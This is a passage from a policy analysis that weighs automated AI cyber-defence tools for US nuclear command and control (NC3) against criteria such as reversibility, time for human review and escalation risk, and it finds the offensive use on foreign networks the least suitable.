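| Minor consequences | Usually, if staff keep their other checks | For an office server, but not for the last working launch link | No, since a rival may see preparation for a strike |
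| Similar commercial use | Yes | Yes, on ordinary networks | Very little |
| Time for review | Usually | Only if it waits for approval | No, if the response is automatic |
| Clear test | For alarms, but missed intruders stay unknown | Partly, since staff can examine the isolated machine | Poor, since the machine belongs to someone else |
| Works without the AI | Yes | Yes, if staff can still isolate machines by hand | Yes, but switching it off does not undo an intrusion |
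| Limits on the worst result | Other detectors and human searches | A reserved route and manual reconnection | Mostly an explanation to the other government |

Software that flags intrusions meets most of the criteria. It mainly lacks a clear test, which regular red-team exercises would partly make up for. If its alarms could lead to an order to disperse forces or prepare weapons, they would need to be handled with more care because the stakes would no longer be minor.

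For software that isolates machines, the answers depend on the machine and on what the engineers allow the software to do. On an NNSA business network, a wrongly isolated server is a nuisance that staff can correct the same day. On a launch link, the same software fails the first mark, and it also fails the third unless it has to wait for approval. Because the risk differs so much between machines, it would be a mistake to approve or reject "automatic isolation" for all of NC3.

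Software that acts on a foreign network fails nearly all the criteria. It would have to judge the intruder's intent, a task to which Lin says AI is poorly suited. Companies may not normally break into other people's computers, so there is no commercial record to learn from. Even a perfectly accurate response could alarm a rival that does not know its purpose. Requiring human approval would give officials time to consider this risk and would satisfy Sisson's rule, but it would hardly help with the other criteria. The officials would still have little evidence about the foreign machine and could not undo the intrusion once the rival had found it.
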